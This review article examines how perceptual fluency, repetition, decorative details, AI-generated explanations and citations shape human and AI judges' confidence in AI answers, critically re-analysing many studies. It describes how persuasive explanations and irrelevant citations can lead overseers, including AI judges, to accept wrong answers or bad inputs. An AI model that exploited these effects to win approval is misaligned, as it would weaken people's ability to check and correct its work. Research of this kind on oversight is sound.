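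In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) made statements easier or harder to read by changing only the colour of the text, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others were in paler or less visible colours such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance level.

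The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online studies in which people read statements shown in high contrast faster but did not believe them more. When they combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

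Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a stronger effect on belief. In two of King-Nyberg's experiments, people who had read the claims a few minutes earlier judged about 73% of them true, compared with 56% among people reading them for the first time. That difference is unusually large. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a smaller average effect.

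| Added material | Evidence | Effect on belief or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant neuroscience | 60 experiments pooled by Bennett and McLaughlin | Mild increase among laypeople |
| Brain image | The original study and ten replications | Little or none |
| Related photo | Five pooled experiments in King-Nyberg | 0.21 to 0.29 standard deviations |
| More readable colours | Reber and Schwarz; Aktepe and Heck | 0.13 at first, none in the later studies |
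| Repetition | 182 studies pooled by Ye and colleagues | 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for small-study effects |

In three datasets covering 29,490 judgments by 247 people, confidence was also higher for repeated statements, and whether the statements were true made no systematic difference. Like the copied web pages described earlier, a repeated statement adds no new evidence.

Fluency can be a useful guide to truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people rely on it because they have learned that easy statements tend to be true. When he made easy statements false more often during training, the effect reversed. Ye and colleagues doubt that fluency fully explains the effect. Repetition may strengthen the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent. They report that the effect persists even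 when people have relevant knowledge or are rewarded for accuracy, but weakens when people judge whether a statement is true on first reading it.

### Learning less and feeling informed

Irrelevant material can also interfere with what is relevant. Educational psychologists use the term "seductive details" for interesting additions that don't help explain a lesson's subject. In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read about how lightning forms. Some versions included extra text and pictures on topics such as people struck by lightning. Students who read those versions remembered fewer of the main ideas and found fewer solutions to problems that required them to apply the explanation. Harp and Mayer concluded that the details lead readers to organise the lesson around the wrong topic.

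Later reviews also found that irrelevant details harm learning. Günter Daniel Rey's 2012 meta-analysis found losses of 0.30 standard deviations for remembering the material and 0.48 for applying it. A larger meta-analysis by Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope (2020) found an average loss of 0.33. These losses are about as large as the effect of repetition on belief.

Learning less makes readers overconfident only if they don't notice it. In *Do illustrations help or harm metacomprehension accuracy?* (2014), Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley tested how well readers judge their own understanding. Students read several science texts with no pictures, explanatory pictures or decorative pictures. They rated how well they had understood each text and then took a test on it. Decorative pictures reduced discrimination, meaning that students' ratings were a poorer guide to which texts they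 had understood.

There is less evidence that irrelevant details raise average confidence. Brittany Cardwell and colleagues found in 2017 that uninformative photos can increase how much people think they know about complicated processes. Similarly, Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience has a stronger effect on self-rated understanding than on convincingness. But neither result includes a test of what people understood, so it is unclear how much of the added confidence was overconfidence.

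## Explanations attached to AI answers

Unlike a decorative photo, an explanation under a chatbot's answer can contain reasons that a reader can check. But the system generates the explanation to support an answer it has already chosen, which isn't true of the statistics given to sports forecasters. Some experiments measure readers' confidence as the probability that the AI's answer is correct, but many use a rating scale or only record whether people accept the answer.

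### Readers' confidence compared with the model's

The results of Steyvers and colleagues bear most directly on overconfidence because participants estimated the probability that each AI answer was correct. The study recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with an AI's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models predate 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

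The researchers picked questions that covered the range of each model's confidence, which gave readers many wrong answers to detect. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default style. The table compares these readers' confidence in the answers with the models' own confidence, as measured from token probabilities.

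| Model | Calibration error (ECE), model | ECE, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were much worse calibrated than the models on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. On the trivia questions, the model and its readers had calibration errors of similar size, but the model was somewhat underconfident while readers still tended to overestimate its accuracy. The AUC figures are more consistent, with token probabilities separating right answers from wrong ones fairly well for all three models and readers doing only slightly better than guesswork. Very little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful therefore reached readers.

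This experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence, because no group saw the answers without them. Participants also had little knowledge of their own. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the AI's help, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right on 39% of those questions.

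Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model writes a convincing explanation for an answer that it assigns a low probability to. First, developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer longer explanations. Second, a model chooses each word to fit the text before it, so after it has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer.

### Longer explanations

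A second experiment, with another 179 people, comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. It varied how certain the answers sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long they were. The shortest answers had no explanation and stated only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words. The short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words and the long ones 64 to 115.

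Short explanations made readers more confident than the bare statement did, and long ones raised their confidence further. Readers did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the answers with long explanations were no more accurate than the others and the added confidence was unjustified.

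However, the design may have hidden some of the explanations' value. The researchers assigned the wordings without regard to the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" could precede an answer that was nearly a guess. Such misleading wording lowers discrimination at every explanation length and would make a small benefit from the reasons hard to see. The prompts also changed what the explanations said. The researchers asked the model to explain why it was unsure for the "not sure" versions, and one short explanation about colliding carts ended by endorsing a different option.

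*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people caught wrong AI answers most often when the explanations were medium-length. In the study, 24 professionals judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had given to questions from a critical-thinking test. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

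These differences are weak evidence about length. Each question came with a single AI answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into three length groups afterwards. There were only seven wrong answers, an average of just over two per group, so the errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot. The low detection rates are more informative, because people missed most of the errors even though the reasoning in the wrong answers contradicted the conclusion. Some participants did notice a "switch at the end". Evidently, a reader can approve an answer because it comes with reasoning, even when that reasoning supports the opposite answer.

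Length does not seem to have the same effect on a model's confidence in its own reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that suppressed or inserted particular phrases in models' reasoning, which also made it much longer or shorter. Average confidence was nearly the same at every length. But working through a problem is different from reading someone else's argument, so this doesn't tell us how an AI judge would react to a long explanation.

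### Wording that matches the model's confidence

In the second experiment, readers were much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this difference to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's token probabilities. For GPT-3.5, the best rule was to write "not sure" when the probability was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

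| Model | Readers' ECE, default explanations | Readers' ECE, matched wording | Readers' AUC, default explanations | Readers' AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

No reader in the experiment saw a full set of matched explanations. The researchers simulated the rule by keeping only the ratings in which the randomly assigned wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since the average for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs they tried was an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65, still better than with the default explanations. The simulation cannot show whether readers who saw many matched explanations would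 learn to rely on the wording more or stop noticing it.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which option to choose instead. That matters less to an overseer who only has to accept an answer or send it back. But the method can only convey uncertainty that shows up in the model's probabilities, so it doesn't flag errors to which the model gives a high probability.

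### Visual puzzles, one stage at a time

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven master's students did visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose and rated again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. For half of the session, the explanation was a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other half, it was a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most affected the answer of DCNet, a specialised puzzle-solving network.

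| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 13 points and left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which stayed at 34% on puzzles the AI had got wrong and fell from 65% to 62% on puzzles it had got right.

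This looks like Oskamp's result, but confidence rose by only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. No group reconsidered its answers a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise may come from having another look. Although the last step looks bad, accuracy rose by 12 points from the first stage to the last while confidence hardly changed, so these students may well have finished better calibrated than they began.

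Explanations don't always raise people's confidence in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw an explanation of an AI's verdict, some saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and others saw neither. Their average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. People were more confident when the AI's own certainty was high, so the scale was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

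In a second puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 students to five groups, each with a different kind of help. Students without AI help solved 25% of the puzzles, and those with it solved between 54% and 61%. Differences among the kinds of AI help were not statistically significant. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, so no group did appreciably better than it would have by accepting every AI answer.

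Students who read Claude's explanations accepted 84% of its correct answers and replaced 16% of its wrong ones with the right option. Students who saw an AI's probability for each option accepted 76% of the correct answers and fixed 38% of the wrong ones. This suggests that explanations make students worse at correcting the AI's errors, but with 20 students per group, the difference in error correction could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The groups also saw answers from different models, which could account for some of the difference.

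### Law-school questions

In a third study, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from GPT-5. The AI was again right on six of the ten, but this time explanations were clearly useful.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
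| GPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read GPT-5's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the answers more persuasive, the students would have corrected fewer errors. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. Still, they left more than half of its errors uncorrected, and the correction rates are based on only four questions. The students rated understanding, clarity and trust but not the probability of being right, so the study can't show whether they became overconfident.

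Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the tasks. Logic questions are already in words, so a written explanation can address the argument directly, whereas readers have to translate a description of shapes back into an image. The explanations may also have differed in quality, since GPT-5 is a stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first study and had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes added the counts to its prompt.

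The prompts in the paper's appendix suggest another reason. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the option it thought best. For the logic questions, they asked GPT-5 to write a sentence or two about how each option related to the argument. Students could use this material to compare the options, and when GPT-5 had chosen the wrong one, its remarks on the correct option might still have been accurate. The material was closer to a fair sample of the evidence than to a case for one side. That would explain why students both accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, since persuasion alone is unlikely to produce both effects.

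The studies can't establish which of these reasons matters most, because they changed the task, the model and the form of the explanation together. It would help a great deal to run an experiment that kept the model and questions the same but gave some students explanations of every option and others an explanation of only the AI's choice.

### Persuading and informing

The idea that AI explanations persuade people without informing them is older than chatbots. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in every earlier study that had found explanations helpful, the AI was more accurate on its own than the people working with it. In one study, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy,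 even an explanation that contains no useful information.

Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions, with an AI whose accuracy matched theirs. For the reviews, people had to say whether the writer's opinion was positive or negative, and the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was a short written argument. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

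In an early trial with the beer reviews, highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer made people accept more wrong answers. Also highlighting words for the opposite answer weakened this effect but did not improve overall accuracy. This only partly fits the suggestion that GPT-5's remarks on every option helped the law-school group.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) makes the strongest claim about current kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

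One group saw only the answers. A second also saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, the long text the model writes before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation from another model, which the researchers had told to argue that the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth saw reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

The paper concludes that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates in its tables do not support this conclusion.

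| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Supporting explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Showing people the reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. If explanations only persuaded, acceptance of both would have risen, so the trace gave people information about which answers were right. It helped them tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did, and even the one-sided explanation helped more than the answer alone.

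The paper describes the two-sided arguments as the only material that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. By these figures, the summary also did both, though by smaller amounts. The introduction reports that traces and supporting explanations increased "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47%, and was 41% to 44% in the others.

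All of these comparisons are imprecise. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, or about 100 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, the difference between two groups could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. The 7-point drop in accepted errors with two-sided arguments and the 4-point rise with supporting explanations are both well within that range. The 15-point rise in accepted right answers with the trace is just outside it, but the range would be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgments.

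The two-sided arguments remain the most promising option for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting errors. They resemble debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposing answers, except that one model writes both sides. But the case against an answer can lack substance. For one integral that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. People using these arguments also rejected about a third of the right answers, compared with a quarter of those that came with the trace.

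Palod and colleagues have better evidence of a problem in how people used explanations they liked. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted more answers (87%, compared with 36% when they did not) but judged fewer of them correctly (56%, compared with 67%). Participants found the supporting explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more often than anything else they were shown, although another model had written it after DeepSeek-R1 answered and it could not show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

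### Explanations that leave little to check

A larger experiment gives more support to the claim about persuasion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of the prediction.

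Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ between the groups. Reliance on the AI rose, but it was highest with the neutral explanations and fell back with the extremely persuasive ones, which people may have found hard to believe. An unplanned analysis found that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why following the AI more often did not help.

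The explanations did not measurably change what the paper calls confidence calibration, which is how steeply accuracy rises with confidence. This is closer to discrimination, as defined earlier, than to calibration. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which overseers often don't. Without that feedback, the explanations might have had a larger effect on confidence.

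The contrast with the entrance-exam problems makes sense if people learn from explanations mainly when the explanations contain something they can check. A wrong solution to an integral has to contain a mistake somewhere, and a reader who remembers some calculus may notice that a step looks odd. An explanation of why a particular student will probably pass can only point to facts already in the table, such as study time and absences, and the prediction may be wrong even if all of them are true. None of these experiments varied only how checkable an explanation was, so this is an untested interpretation of the pattern across studies.

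Judgments outside the laboratory are often of the second kind. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 real entries to a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that both groups with AI help moved towards its recommendations, and that those who saw reasons moved further, especially when the AI recommended rejection. This shows that reasons add influence, but not that they cause errors, since following a recommendation more often is not in itself a mistake. The stronger effect on rejections still matters, because an entry that fails the first screening may not be looked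 at again.

### AI judges reading explanations

The overseer may itself be a language model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The judges saw the forecast and the figures used to make it, such as consumption in earlier weeks. In some conditions they also saw how much each figure had contributed to the forecast, the program's past error rates, or a written explanation by one of the two models.

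In the first test, the judges chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With only the forecast and its inputs, they chose the right range 36% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.33. When they also saw the contribution scores and error rates, accuracy was 42% and confidence was 3.81. With the written explanation added, accuracy was 39% and confidence was 3.92. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, so the judges became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate. Most of the rise in confidence came from the scores and error rates, and the further rise after the explanation was not significant in this test.

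In the second test, some judges read the explanation for the forecast they were judging, and others read one written for a different week. The experiments with people lack this control.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The real explanation raised confidence significantly. The mismatched one raised it by nearly as much, but that increase fell just short of significance, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. The data are consistent with that, but both effects are small, about a tenth of a point, and the lack of a significant difference between them doesn't show that they are equal.

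Explanations had a much larger effect in another test. The researchers altered the past consumption figures for some weeks, making winter use implausibly low and summer use implausibly high, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of the forecasts based on altered figures as unreliable when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they did. The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures but included no warning that the figures made no sense for the season.

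The judges also became slightly more willing to trust the ordinary forecasts, calling 98% of them reliable instead of 95%. The explanations therefore seem to have made the judges more accepting of both kinds of forecast. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how common bad inputs are. In the experiment, half the forecasts in each comparison were based on altered figures, so average accuracy fell from 62.5% to about 57%. If only one forecast in twenty were bad, the explanations would raise the same judges' accuracy from about 92% to 94%, even though the judges would miss 85% of the bad forecasts instead of 70%. A developer who tested the explanations on ordinary cases and looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that they had improved oversight.

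## Citations attached to AI answers

Readers can examine the reasons in an explanation on the spot, but with a citation they have to look up the source to find the reasons. Readers who don't look it up can still judge the answer by the source's name, or by the fact that it has a source at all. Psychologists were studying the effect of a source's name decades before chatbots could cite sources.

### The same text under another name

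Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, gave people articles that argued for a position on a disputed subject, such as antihistamine drugs. The same text persuaded more readers when it was attributed to a credible source than to one they distrusted. According to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the data, this difference had disappeared four weeks later. Readers had discounted the untrustworthy material at first, but over time they stopped connecting it with its source and came to accept it.

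The first result is reasonable under Bayes' rule, because a claim is more likely to be true when it comes from a source that is usually right. The fading is harder to defend, because the distrusted sources did not become more reliable in those four weeks. The study measured changes of opinion, not overconfidence. It still suggests a gap in the research on AI citations, which measures people's reactions within minutes and so could miss readers who notice a poor citation but remember only the claim a month later.

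Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a similar design with AI as the source. They showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had given to nine search queries, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. They told one group that AI had written the answers and another that it had not. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, from 1 to 7.

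People who thought the text was not by AI trusted it 0.04 points more. That difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test, in which Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled the group labels to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The same people were also 0.14 points more willing to share the answer with a friend, and that difference held up. So the AI label made people slightly less willing to share the text, but may not have affected their trust in it.

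### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the best-known claim about AI citations, that even random ones make people trust an answer more. In the experiment, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences.

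Some participants saw no citations and others saw one or five. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer and taking the top results. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 were instead shown links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. If people had treated each citation as separate evidence, five citations should have raised trust well above its level with one, unless the first had already brought trust close to its limit.

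According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the analysis does not test this properly. In the statistical model, valid citations raise trust by 0.39 points, and random ones reduce that gain by 0.27, which leaves trust 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The paper reports no significance test for that difference, and by a rough calculation its margin of error is about 0.2 points either way. The only direct comparison is limited to answers whose random citations people had checked. Trust in these answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

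The study's design does give the claim some indirect support. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and readers saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same, so the extra trust in answers with citations was mostly a response to the bracketed numbers.

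This makes it hard to explain why people trusted random citations less than valid ones. If the 0.27-point gap arose only among the tenth of answers that people checked, the gap for those answers would have to be about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with valid ones would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale.

Much of the gap more likely comes from chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. This problem also affects the main result, so the evidence that citations raise trust is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

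People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Finding a random citation did not lower their trust in the chatbot's next few answers. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than those who saw one (24 of 96), though they also had more citation numbers to hover over.

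### Broken links and marked uncertainty

Li and Aral tested clickable links in a much larger sample. Adding links to Google's answers raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Links also led people to spend about six seconds longer on each answer, so some probably looked at the sources.

In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. However, they altered only one link per answer, so the experiment mainly shows that readers didn't react to a single bad link. Readers might react differently if every link in an answer were false.

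One of the unaltered answers gives better evidence of misplaced trust. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI listed measures against deflation, such as higher public spending and tax cuts, and linked to an article about how governments fight deflation. Links clearly raised trust on only three topics, and inflation was one of them, so the links made people more willing to believe an answer that was partly the opposite of the truth.

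The experiment also tested colour-coded uncertainty, with some well-supported statements highlighted in green and some doubtful ones in orange. This lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence makes people less trusting whether that confidence is high or low.

The data do not support the part about high confidence, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours. If each version made up about half of the answers, orange alone accounts for nearly all of the fall in trust, and highlighting in both colours hardly changed it. The researchers had put orange on claims that other web pages contradicted, so readers had good reason to trust those answers less. This fits the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people are less confident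 in an answer when it begins with "I am not sure".

### What users and researchers prefer

Votes on real questions offer another way to study citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people put questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks of 2025, they collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models. They then estimated how much various features of an answer affected its chance of winning:

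log odds that A beats B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's feature − B's feature)

A positive β means that users tend to prefer answers with more of a given feature, such as length or the number of citations, measured on a standardised scale. For the number of citations, β was 0.21.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited claim with the web page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equally good, adding one standardised unit of either kind of citation to one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

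Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but they stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with many citations may be better in other ways, such as by covering more of what the user asked. Users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.33), which have room for more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group includes pages on a related topic and claims that go slightly beyond their source, which are harder to spot than a link about something else entirely.

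A vote also doesn't show what the voter believes, because someone may choose the answer with more links to have more to read, without thinking it is more likely to be correct. The result shows that a developer who trains a model to win such votes will reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, and those that cited social media and community sites did slightly better. The researchers found that the Wikipedia articles cited in losing answers were often too broad for the question or out of date. If that is why those answers lost, users were judging whether the source suited the question, not just counting links.

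Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem to be more discerning. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers had chosen between two AI answers to a scientific question. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they calculated as:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0.

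An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its diversity was one standard deviation higher relative to its rival, and 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations. In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with or working towards PhDs, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the same increase in citations lowered it by 6.5. With these experts, an answer's chance of winning also fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation increase in mismatches between its citation numbers and its reference list.

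This doesn't necessarily contradict the Search Arena result, because the two analyses measured different effects. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations while holding diversity constant, so their extra citations would often be repeated references to the same papers. A citation to a new paper usually raises both the number of citations and their diversity, which have opposite effects. The results therefore suggest that researchers are not impressed by repetition, which is the correct response under Bayes' rule, but they don't show that researchers object to an additional source.

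The analysis also accounted for each answer's length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. The researchers who voted could look up the cited papers and were better able to judge them than most users of a public website. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

### AI judges and reference lists

Hou and colleagues had four open models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, judge the same pairs of answers. The models could not open the cited papers. In the larger set, they preferred answers with more diverse citations, as the researchers did, but the effect was about three to four times as strong, at 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation.

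The four AI judges reacted differently to the number of citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 12.8 points less likely to win with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points less likely with Llama, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. In the smaller set, the human experts penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, but none of the four AI judges clearly did, even though an AI judge can detect such a mismatch without opening any papers.

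The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing its text. This experiment gives better evidence of what influences the judges than a correlation would.

| Change to the reference list | Effect on the judges' preference for the answer |
|---|---|
| Future publication years, wrong past years or scrambled titles | 5.9 to 20.1 points lower |
| Web addresses swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 points lower, significant for two of the four judges |

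The judges reacted to damaged references, so they were not simply counting references. But every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a publication date in the future is obviously impossible. Perhaps a random past year made the research look outdated.

Swapping the web addresses had the smallest effect, although it would matter most to a person checking a claim, because the links would lead to the wrong papers. A judge without web access is unlikely to notice the swap, so its approval of an answer with citations is very weak evidence that the sources support the claims.

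### When sources correct errors

Trust ratings and votes don't directly measure whether citations make people overconfident. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and confidence and found that sources can help.

The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They took the questions from children's books of surprising facts, choosing ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers also had an explanation, three clickable sources or both. Participants gave their own final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

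| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Confidence | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 4.55 | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 5.26 | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 5.50 | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 5.83 | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as improving their accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that citations do more than make an answer look better.

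Confidence also rose, including on questions the AI got wrong. With sources, people still got 68% of those questions wrong, but their average confidence was half a point higher than without sources. They probably became more confident in some of their wrong answers, though the paper does not report confidence separately for participants' right and wrong answers.

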